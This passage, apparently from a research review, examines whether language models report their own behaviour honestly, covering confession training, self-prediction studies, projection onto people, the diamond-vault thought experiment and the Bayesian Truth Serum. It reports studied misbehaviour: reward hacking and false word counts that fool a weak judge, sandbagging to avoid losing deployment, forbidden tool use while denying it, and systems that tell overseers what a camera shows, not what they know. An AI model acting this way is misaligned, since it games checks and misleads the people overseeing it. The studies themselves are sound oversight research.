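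OpenAI's "confessions" extend the idea to the model's own misconduct. After the main answer, the model writes a second report listing what the answer should have done and whether it did so. A separate judge rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore be rewarded both for cheating and for admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives the average chance that the model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, would misbehave and not confess as 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, not just those with misbehaviour, so if the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

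Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward. A model may find it easier to trick the tests than to write working code, but once it has tricked them, it can just show the judge how. OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that counted words badly. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences so that they appeared to follow the instructions. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

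This was a favourable case, because even a poor judge can check a word count once someone points to the sentence. The main objection to confession training is that a model may learn to confess only what the judge could see. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of discovering a subtle trick by itself and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. If the model loses the same amount of reward in either case, it does better to keep quiet or admit some minor fault instead. Developers could plant known tricks in training and reward the model for reporting them, but they would be relying on it to also report tricks they had not thought of.

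One of Barak and colleagues' results shows how this could happen. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, full confessions appeared to become less common after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. A judge can check wrong answers much more easily than the reason for them. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, so the result is only weak evidence for the objection. The researchers also acknowledge that confessions may miss problems that nobody knows to ask about.

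### What a question about others leaves out

An indirect question loses the most information when the answer depends on a particular conversation. Only the model that booked the flights, or someone with its instructions, could report that it had orders to favour American Airlines. Asking how often AI agents have secret objectives would at best give a general rate. Indirect questions also work poorly for unusual preferences, such as those that Plunkett and colleagues created, because a character's random tastes are hard to predict from those of typical buyers.

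For general tendencies, the loss may be much smaller. GPT-4o predicted Llama's response to "Are you sure?" about as well as Llama did, but GPT-4o had learned from Llama's record, and a question about AI systems in general supplies no such record. Without one, the asker has to assume that the model is typical, and even models with nearly identical training can differ greatly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. No single answer could be accurate for all 20. A direct question would do better only if each model could accurately report its own rate, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

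## Asking a model how AI systems in general behave

Asking a model about itself is worthwhile only if its answer is better than an answer about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour, asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and checked both predictions against what each model did. Answers to the second, generic-subject question predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself.

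### How the comparison works

The study covers nine behavioural evaluations. Three use MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. They measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it gives up a correct answer when the user insists on another option (sycophancy), and how often it picks an option it believes is wrong because that option earns more points (reward hacking). DiscrimEval measures whether an applicant's demographic group changes a model's decisions in areas such as loans, jobs and parole. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure and counts how often it uses a forbidden tool, and MASK measures how often pressure makes a model assert something it doesn't believe.

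In two evaluations from τ²-bench, the model works as an airline's customer service agent while a user keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One measures how often the model breaks the policy, and the other how often it transfers the user to a human. The ninth evaluation uses Anthropic's scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die.

The researchers measured a rate for each condition in each evaluation. For sycophancy, a condition is one academic subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. If Llama-3.3-70B answers 16 of 20 philosophy questions correctly and then abandons 8 of those answers, its rate for philosophy is 50%. The model has to predict this rate for every subject.

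The main score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. It is +1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and about 0 if they don't help distinguish high-rate conditions from low-rate ones. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores 0, as Llama did by answering "0" for every subject. The correlation ignores the overall level, so predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% for rates of 50%, 60% and 70% would score +1 despite being 40 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured errors in level separately.

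Even a perfect forecaster could not reach a correlation of +1, because the measured rates contain noise. With only 16 answers, a true rate of 50% can easily produce a measured rate from 25% to 75%. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could achieve, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out combinations of model and evaluation whose ceiling was below about 0.71.

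They also guarded against choosing the wording that happened to give the best result. For eight of the nine evaluations, they tried different versions of each question on some of the conditions, then fixed their choices and wrote down their predictions before scoring the remaining conditions once. They reserved the ninth evaluation entirely for this final test. Nine of the thirteen predictions held, one held in part and three failed.

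The pool had twelve entries from six labs. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off.

### How well each question predicted behaviour

The researchers asked each question with different amounts of information. In the simplest version, the model saw only a description of the situation, such as a user disagreeing with a correct answer about philosophy. In a fuller version, it saw the exact test items and made a prediction for each one. The table gives the correlations with measured behaviour. The last column predicts a model's rates from the average of the other models' measured rates, without asking any question.

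| Evaluation | Itself, description only | AI agents in general, description only | Itself, exact items | AI agents in general, exact items | Other models' measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Exam accuracy | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
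| Reward hacking | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking airline policy | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing user to a human | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| MASK | +0.08 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail and similar | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| **Average** | **+0.04** | **+0.16** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** | **+0.53** |

When models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless, with an average correlation of +0.04. The generic-subject question reached +0.16, which is still weak. Showing models the exact items improved their predictions on both questions, and the gap between the two became too small to distinguish from chance. Even the highest of the four averages, a correlation of 0.28, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rates between conditions, compared with about 28% for a correlation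 of 0.53.

On sycophancy, Llama's predictions about itself reached +0.20 when it saw the exact items, while predictions based on the other models' average behavior reached +0.37. The other models' behavior was therefore a better guide to the subjects in which Llama gives in most often than Llama's own predictions were.

Other models' answers about themselves also helped predict the target model's behaviour. When the researchers averaged these answers and used the result as the prediction, the correlation was +0.35, against +0.24 for the target's own answers. Most of the gain probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes, as it does when voters' expectations are combined. A single model's answers correlated no better with other models' behaviour (+0.25) than with its own (+0.27).

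The advantage of asking about AI systems in general is less certain when the model sees only a description. In a follow-up on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question from the model to AI systems in general, and the correlation rose from +0.11 to +0.19. But the description still addressed the model as "you". When they rewrote it to be about "an AI assistant", the question about the model scored +0.07 and the general one +0.06. When the model saw the exact items, all the wordings scored between +0.32 and +0.38. The evidence that asking about the model itself adds nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking about AI in general is better.

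### The flattering shift

Naming the model did change the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models' estimates for themselves were lower than their estimates for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw a description and 9 when they saw the exact items. Models predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points with a description and 2 with the items, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. On DiscrimEval, where neither direction is flattering, naming the model made little difference.

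*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* found a similar bias in claims about altruism. The gap was widest for Grok 4 Fast, which claimed 89% altruism and showed 56%. But the study had no matching question about AI in general, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from asking the model about itself.

Some of the shift may come from models reading "would you" as a question about what they ought to do, rather than from flattery in the ordinary sense. In the follow-up on wording, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions based on a description were exactly 0, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed to AI in general. In the explanations that accompanied predictions for individual items, a model asked about itself would state a policy ("I would not") and predict 0. Asked about a typical assistant, the same model predicted 100, reasoning that such an assistant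 "will heavily weight the user's confidence". On this reading, the model's answer about itself was an honest report of its standards rather than of its expected behaviour.

Asking about AI agents in general removes much of this downward bias. Across all nine evaluations, predictions from a description were on average 19 points too low when they were about the model itself and 7 points too low when they were about AI agents in general. Predictions from the exact items were 9 and 2 points too low, respectively.

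The generic predictions were less biased, but individually they were no more accurate. With a description, the average size of the error was 25 points for the question about the model and 27 points for the generic one. With the items, it was 23 and 24. The generic predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their errors partly cancelled in the average. On reward hacking, for example, models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic predictions were 31 points too high.

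On PropensityBench, the answers to both questions greatly underestimated misuse. The models said they would never use the forbidden tool, but they used it about 42% of the time. Their estimates for AI agents in general averaged about 7%. These estimates gave some indication of which situations were more dangerous, but someone who took them at face value would still have thought misuse was rare. An evaluator can use the generic-subject question to reduce a known bias across many conditions, but should not treat any one answer as a measured rate.

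Blandfort and Pawar compared self and generic levels only after seeing the test results, so their written expectations did not cover this comparison. The shift appeared on all six harmful evaluations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether this model is unusual

Suppose most models give in on 20% of law questions and 30% of philosophy questions, while Llama gives in on 60% of law questions and 30% of philosophy questions. An accurate answer about AI systems in general would be 20% for law and 30% for philosophy. That answer would be right about Llama on philosophy but would understate how often it gives in on law questions, which is the reason an evaluator might worry about Llama in particular.

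How much this matters depends on how far models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the variation in each evaluation as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The other models' average then accounts for 44% of the variation that could be predicted, and 56% is left for anything peculiar to the model.

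The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking, so an evaluator loses little by asking a general question about either. It was 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. These are upper limits, since a model may have stable quirks it could never report. The airline policy figure is also rough because it comes from only seven conditions. The other models' average had reached +0.32 on the conditions used to choose question wordings, but was −0.09 in the final test.

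On airline policy, where the model-specific share is large and a useful self-report would therefore do best, no method of asking the model about itself scored above +0.15, even when the researchers showed it its own past rates. The generic-subject question did no better. To find out whether a model is unusual in this kind of behaviour, an evaluator has to measure the behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether a model's answers about itself contained information specific to that model. For each condition, they subtracted the model's generic answer from its answer about itself, and subtracted the other models' average rate from the model's measured rate. If a model's answers about itself reflected an unusual tendency to give in on law questions, both differences should have been high for law. Across four versions of this test, the correlations between the two differences ranged from −0.03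 to +0.05, and none was clearly different from zero.

One result is more favourable to self-reports. With the exact items, models' predictions about themselves contained some information that the other models' average lacked, mainly on DiscrimEval and sycophancy (a correlation of +0.12 after accounting for that average). This could be a small amount of self-knowledge, but a model could also get the same result by noticing something about the items that affects AI systems in general and that the average missed.

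When nobody can measure the model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using either a generic-subject question or measurements of a similar model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps to judge the second option, because it compared how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks. It recorded 23 habits, such as whether a model asks the user questions before it starts. The average similarity between two models was 0.80, where 1 means identical habits. Models in the GPT-5.6 family averaged 0.93 with one another, so measurements of one would predict another's habits well. Claude models averaged only 0.77, so models from the same developer are not always that similar. The models' own descriptions matched their most common behaviour on roughly half of the 23 habits, which the researchers considered too few for self-reports to replace observation.

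### Questions about another named model

An evaluator could also ask one model about another by name. Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models predict the behaviour of all six, including itself. If the models had self-knowledge, each should have predicted its own behaviour best. Their predictions of exam accuracy correlated at +0.16 with actual results for themselves and +0.15 for the other named models. All five other models predicted Llama's results better than Llama did.

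On PropensityBench, every model denied that any named model, including a competitor's, would use the forbidden tool. Replacing "you" with another model's name would therefore not have avoided the denial. Only the question about AI agents in general produced answers that varied with the situation. The denials may occur because developers train models not to accuse specific systems of misconduct, but the experiment did not test this.

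When the models saw the exact exam questions, their predictions showed signs of projection. A model's predictions about another named model correlated at +0.28 with its own results and at +0.21 with the other model's results. It may have judged how hard a question was by starting to work it out, and so attributed its own difficulties to the other model. If this effect were strong, questions about others would reveal something about the respondent, as survey researchers hope they do with people. But these correlations came from the data used to choose question wordings, and the models' advantage in predicting their own exam results nearly vanished in the final test.

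### Whether models hide what they know

These results could mean that models don't know how they behave, or that they know and won't say. One attempt to find out used a list experiment, in which models gave only a total for a list of items, without answering for each one. Across six models and four evaluations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour (margin of error about ±0.1). The method used about half of the study's budget for prediction calls, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result.

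That result would be good evidence against concealment in people, but it is weaker evidence in language models. The method works only if the respondent recognises that the count protects it and therefore answers honestly. A model trained to deny misconduct could leave the sensitive item out of its count.

Other changes in wording affected particular models. Llama 4 Maverick denied everything on PropensityBench when asked formally. When asked in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, it gave non-zero estimates for 9 of 23 conditions, and its predictions reached a correlation of about +0.47. The other models gave only denials or noise in response to the same wording. A version of randomised response also reached +0.47 on sycophancy for one model, but the information came from how often the model chose the evasive answer, not from honest admissions. Promising anonymity made no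 difference.

Models denied misbehaviour more when the question described it more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated that it would engage in reward hacking 75% of the time, but 0% when the researchers described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimate fell from 44% to 8%. Neither model had become less likely to reward hack, so the wording must have caused the change. This is good evidence that models adjust their answers to avoid looking bad, but not that they are hiding accurate estimates. When Blandfort and Pawar pushed models to give more non-zero answers, the correlations between those answers and the models' behaviour usually fell.

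When models are shown the exact items, their errors are less likely to come from ignorance of the situation, but the researchers acknowledge they still cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

### Training a model on its own record

A simple way to teach a model its own tendencies is to show it a record of its measured rates. This raised the correlation for models' predictions about themselves to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28. In a further comparison, models had no advantage in reading their own records, reaching +0.24 with their own and +0.25 with other models' records.

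Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on their own behaviour. They gave each model groups of sample questions, along with the percentage of such questions to which it had answered yes. All four became better at predicting their own answers to new kinds of question. But the training also changed how the models answered, which creates what the researchers call a fixed-point problem. A model learns to describe how it behaved before training, but the training may have changed that behaviour. Training it again on the new behaviour may change it again, so the process succeeds only if it reaches a point where learning the description no longer changes the behaviour.

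This problem is more serious for some models than others. The researchers measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. Training changed this gap by an average of 5 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, which was nearly at a fixed point after one round, and by 27 points for Llama. They conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing the model as it was before training.

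Training can also appear to create self-knowledge by making a model more typical. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on DiscrimEval rose by 0.22. The correlation between other models' average and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13, although that average doesn't use Llama's reports. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from Llama becoming easier to predict, which leaves about 0.09 for self-knowledge.

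Two other studies suggest that developers can reduce the drift. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change if the prompt were different. Penalising departures from the original model's behaviour on 1% of the training samples kept the model's ordinary answers essentially unchanged. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used a similar penalty when training the same model to report whether removing a hint would change its answer. Some drift remained, but where the old and new behaviour differed, its reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training example described the old behaviour. On two other tasks, the figures were 82% and 63%. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

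To find out why, Guo and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that altered its answer also tended to alter its report about the answer, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The model seems to have learned to use the same internal process for both, which would explain how its reports could reflect changes that weren't mentioned in the training examples.

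But these reports concern one prompt at a time, and Blandfort and Pawar found that skill at predicting single replies does not carry over to describing general tendencies. When they trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, as Binder and colleagues had done, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across conditions only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. So even if a penalty on drift solves the fixed-point problem, it may not teach a model how often it gives in to users.

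### Stronger models and recognisable tests

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not give clearly more accurate self-reports than the smaller models did. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a real improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores also tended to give better self-reports, but there were too few entries to rule out chance. With the exact items, the stronger models' predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the stronger models' own, so any improvement seems to come from better general knowledge of AI assistants.

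Some models never misbehaved on some of the evaluations that simulate longer tasks. GPT-5.5 did not use a forbidden tool in any PropensityBench test condition, and neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 took a harmful action in the blackmail and similar scenarios. The researchers had to exclude these cases because there was no variation to predict. A model that said "I would never do that" in one of them would have been correct, at least in the test. The low scores for self-reports therefore come only from cases where behaviour varied, and they are little evidence of whether a very safe model can correctly report that it is safe.

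The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. If so, the measured rates would be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use, and a self-report that disagreed with the test could still be right about ordinary use. The study's comparisons cannot show whether this happened. Its use of public benchmarks is less of a problem. Models may have read about these tests during training, but that should have helped them predict their own results, and they still predicted them poorly.

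### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between what models say about themselves and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they asked five models which entity they preferred in each pair from a set of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to. Each model's preference ranking correlated with the ranking implied by its advice at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the prompting that discouraged refusals, the models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less.

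These correlations are far above any in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but the task is much easier. A model makes nearly the same judgement when it says which charity it prefers as when it says which one a user should support, and admitting a preference is not embarrassing. The model also has to choose between only two options. Blandfort and Pawar's models did better with this kind of choice too. The correlation was +0.22 when they had to say in which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave, and +0.04 when they had to give a rate.

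The link weakened when the behaviour was less like the question. Slama and colleagues told five models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, although the samples were too small to detect a small one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. The stated choices of its seven models were so consistent that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it.

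Even the strong result for donation advice does not show that the models know themselves. If all five models prefer the same entities, one model's preferences would predict another's advice almost as well as they predict its own. Slama and colleagues did not make that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement is specific to each model.

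## Asking a model what people would say

Language models learn from human writing, so they may be better informed about people than about themselves. Someone who doubts a model's account of itself could therefore ask it what people would do or say. A reply that 70% of people would return a lost wallet is a forecast about people, which an experiment could check. It reveals something about the model only if the model bases its guesses about people partly on its own dispositions, as people do. For a factual question, such as whether a video is genuine, a forecast of what people would say gives the right answer only when people would be right.

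### Socially approved answers

Models show social desirability bias, as people do. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items each conversation contained. When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, it scored 2.87 out of 5 for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings and stress. With 20 items, it scored 2.02, and its scores on the four more admired traits rose. The average shift towards the desirable end was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation of people's scores.

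The items were the same in both cases, so the shift must have come from seeing them together. Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that someone was assessing them. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. Rewriting every item in the negative cut the shift by about half. The researchers did not compare the scores with behaviour, so the single-item answers may not be accurate either.

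The bias persists when a model answers for somebody else instead of itself. Researchers sometimes simulate survey respondents by giving a model a description of a person and asking how that person would answer. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) created 5,441 such respondents to match the American National Election Studies, the survey that Rothschild and Wolfers used. They then compared the simulated answers to ten questions with real ones. On racial diversity, GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same answer for every simulated person, while real people's answers varied much more.

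The researchers tried four changes to the prompt. The first replaced loaded words with neutral ones, asked what "this respondent" would think, and where possible asked about a policy instead of a social group. The second reversed the direction of the question. The third told the model to value logic and evidence, and the fourth told it to answer sincerely because nobody would judge the answers. The researchers used a score that is 0 when simulated and real answers have the same distribution and rises towards 1 as they diverge. The neutral third-person wording lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 0.103 to 0.079. The appeal to logic raised it to 0.143 and the appeal to sincerity to 0.148, perhaps because mentioning honesty and judgement also suggests that the answers are being assessed. Reversing the questions gave unstable results, partly because it sometimes changed their meaning.

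The neutral wording improved the match on nine of the ten questions for a small Llama model and on six for GPT-4.1-mini, but a larger Llama model improved significantly on only two. The researchers changed the vocabulary, the grammatical person and sometimes the topic together, so it is unclear how much the third person contributed. The new wording more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's divergence on income inequality. Chapala and colleagues point out that reducing the bias doesn't help if the model is wrong about what a group believes.

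A model may also react to a sensitive topic even when the question hides its purpose. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and 11 models judge invented individuals, for example by saying how likely they would be to hire them. The researchers varied each individual's characteristics at random to estimate the effect of nationality or gender without asking about prejudice. This method reduces social desirability bias in people, but it did not do so in models, and those trained to follow instructions tended to favour marginalised groups. For instance, German participants felt more distant from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. Less explicit tests still found biases against marginalised groups in the models.

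Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers the approved behaviour models learn in training. The respondents in their study gave their own judgements rather than predicting anyone else's, so it is only indirect evidence about asking a model what people would say. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a disguise that works on people will also work on models.

Forecasts about people can be flattering too. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) compared GPT-4's predictions with people's behaviour in six versions of a game about sharing money. The versions differed only in a verb, such as "give", "take" or "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be more altruistic in the "steal" version, but it overestimated how altruistic they would be.

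### Whether models project onto people

GPT-4's optimistic forecasts might come from a tendency to describe people favorably, or from projecting its own inclination to be generous onto them. Comparing a model's choices with its forecasts can't show which explanation is right, because the same texts may have shaped both. If most writers approve of sharing, a model could learn to share and separately learn to expect sharing from others.

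A better test would change the model's disposition and see whether its forecasts move. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to share money and another to keep it, using examples that contain nothing about what other people do, and then ask both copies how many people would share. Suppose the first copy shares 90% of the time and forecasts 65% for people, while the second shares 10% of the time and forecasts 45%. The weight that the forecasts give to the model's own disposition is

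(65 − 45) / (90 − 10) = 0.25

People haven't changed between the two forecasts, so the difference comes from the model. The researchers would also have to ask for the forecasts in a different format from the training examples, because a copy that has learned to print "share" might just print it again.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, changed the disposition through the prompt instead. They had four models play students facing everyday decisions. The models' free choices were too one-sided to compare (GPT-4 chose to write a term paper alone for all 40 students), so the researchers assigned a choice and asked what percentage of people would agree. GPT-4 estimated that 60% of people would vote for a space research proposal when it was assigned a vote for the proposal, and 40% when it was assigned a vote against. This 20-point gap is slightly larger than the 17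 points found in people. On the term paper, however, GPT-4's gap was only 0.3 points, compared with 21.5 in people. Of the 16 gaps across models and stories, 12 were statistically significant.

These gaps show that a choice in the prompt can influence a forecast. They are weak evidence about whether the model projects its own dispositions onto others, because the choice was a character's. The model may have treated that choice as a clue to what is popular, or imitated the way people answer such questions.

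*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the fine-tuning test, although it was not a study of projection. It trained two versions of GPT-4o on a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the second player sees that choice before making its own. The second player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own earnings. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its earnings and to what it would earn if the other player adopted the same strategy. Both sets of 400 training examples assumed that 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection.

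The researchers then recorded how often each version cooperated and how often it expected the other player to do so.

| Situation | GPT-4o: own | GPT-4o: predicted | Rational: own | Rational: predicted | Moral: own | Moral: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 97% | 53% | 100% | 50% | 98% | 85% |
| After the other cooperates | 98% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| After the other defects | 2% | 33% | 0% | 46% | 6% | 17% |

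The middle row looks like projection. The moral version usually returned cooperation and expected 80% of others to do the same, while the rational version never did and expected 50% to. By the formula above, the weight is about a third. But the two versions' predictions for the first move differed by 35 points, even though they were almost equally willing to cooperate when moving first themselves. The moral version also returned cooperation slightly less often than the original GPT-4o but expected more of it from others.

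The moral version may also have learned to describe the other player as a copy of itself, because its training examples involved imagining an opponent who plays the same strategy. It did much the same in a game outside its training data, where one player accepts or rejects another's offer. Across six sets of payoffs, it accepted between 2% and 72% of the time, and its predictions for the other player, which ranged from 5% to 69%, closely followed its own choices. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people accepted between 81% and 96% of the time. Its predictions were therefore much closer to its own behavior than to people's. But the prompt did not say whether the other player was a person, so the model may not have been predicting what a person would do.

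### The intended answer and the human answer

Even if a model's forecasts about people are free of flattery and projection, they can omit information the model has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show, which requires working out what will happen in the vault, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera. The owner can watch the camera feed but cannot follow everything the system does.

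Suppose the owner believes that thieves fake the picture on one night in a thousand. Tonight the picture shows the diamond, so the owner is about 99.9% sure it is there. The system has inferred that a thief probably replaced the picture with a recording, and it assigns a 95% probability to the diamond being gone. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, the intended answer is "no", which follows from the system's own understanding. A person judging by the visible evidence would answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues call a system that gives the intended answer a direct translator and one that gives the human answer a human simulator.

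Proofs by Friedl and colleagues about fallible checkers showed that training can produce a human simulator. When people know what happened, because the picture is genuine or the tampering is obvious, a human simulator gives the same answer as a system that gives the intended answer, so both earn the same reward. The intended answer may also be harder to learn, since the system has to translate its own concepts into the owner's. For example, it might represent the vault as a list of what is at each point in space and need to convert that into "the diamond is in the thief's bag".

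Friedl and colleagues analyse this problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, and separate symbols mark events, decisions and rewards. For the vault, the diagram would include these arrows:

location of the diamond → picture ← tampering

picture → owner's judgement → reward ← system's answer

No arrow leads directly from the diamond's location to the reward, so two nights with the same picture produce the same reward for the same answer, wherever the diamond is. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for an observer who cannot see it directly. Better instruments can make a latent variable visible. Neptune was latent for astronomers, who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A second camera could likewise show the owner where the diamond is, but Christiano and colleagues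 don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them.

### Comparing the two answers

The owner could ask the system both whether the diamond is there and what a person watching the camera would say. On the night of the theft, the two kinds of system would answer as follows.

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
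| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Would a person watching the camera say it is? | Yes | Yes |

Both systems answer the second question correctly. It is only about what a person would conclude from the picture, so a system can answer it without revealing anything the camera missed. The direct translator's two answers differ, so the owner learns that the picture is misleading and the vault needs checking. The human simulator's two answers agree, as they would on an ordinary night. Comparing the answers therefore helps only if the answer to the first question is honest.

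Rewarding a system for giving different answers would not solve this, because the system could invent differences. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for eliciting what AI systems know, describes a similar problem. Some entrants suggested rewarding systems whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. But a system could earn that reward by choosing at random among the possibilities the picture leaves open.

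Other entrants proposed looking inside the system for the computation that predicts what people will believe. One version would train a second model to predict human answers from the system's internal activity, and treat success as a sign of a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center replies that a human simulator could scramble this computation so that the second model cannot use it. This worst-case argument shows that passing the test would not prove a system honest, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a system that scrambles its predictions.

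## The Bayesian Truth Serum and the surprisingly popular answer

Unlike the indirect questions described so far, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives respondents a reason to answer honestly, even when nobody can check their answers. The MIT professor Drazen Prelec published the method in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and predict what percentage of people will choose each option. They earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

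The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant to reward honesty whether an opinion is common or rare. Paying people for giving the most popular answer would be simpler, but Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that it would give anyone who suspected their opinion was unusual a reason to hide it.

### The score

A respondent who gives answer k receives

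ln(sₖ / gₖ) + α × Σⱼ sⱼ ln(pⱼ / sⱼ)

In the first part, sₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and gₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. In the second part, pⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, sⱼ is that answer's actual share, and Σⱼ sums over all possible answers. The asker chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

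The first part, called the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. It works like the logarithmic scoring rule in the earlier example with two models, so respondents do best by predicting what they really expect. When α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero, and respondents compete for a fixed amount of money.

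### Why honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec give the example of a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return. Suppose people who have done so guess that 40% of respondents have, while people who haven't guess 20%. Both groups think exaggerators are a minority, but exaggerators think the minority is larger.

Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects 40% of respondents to predict 40%, and the other 60% to predict 20%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 26.4%. If this person's guess is right, "yes" will earn ln(0.40 / 0.264) = +0.42, while "no", with a share of 60% against a predicted 71.3%, will earn −0.17. Someone who has never exaggerated expects "no" to have a share of 80% against a predicted 75.5%, which would earn +0.06, and expects "yes" to earn −0.14. Both expect to do better by telling the truth. (These figures treat each person's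 best guess as exact, but the proof allows for uncertainty.)

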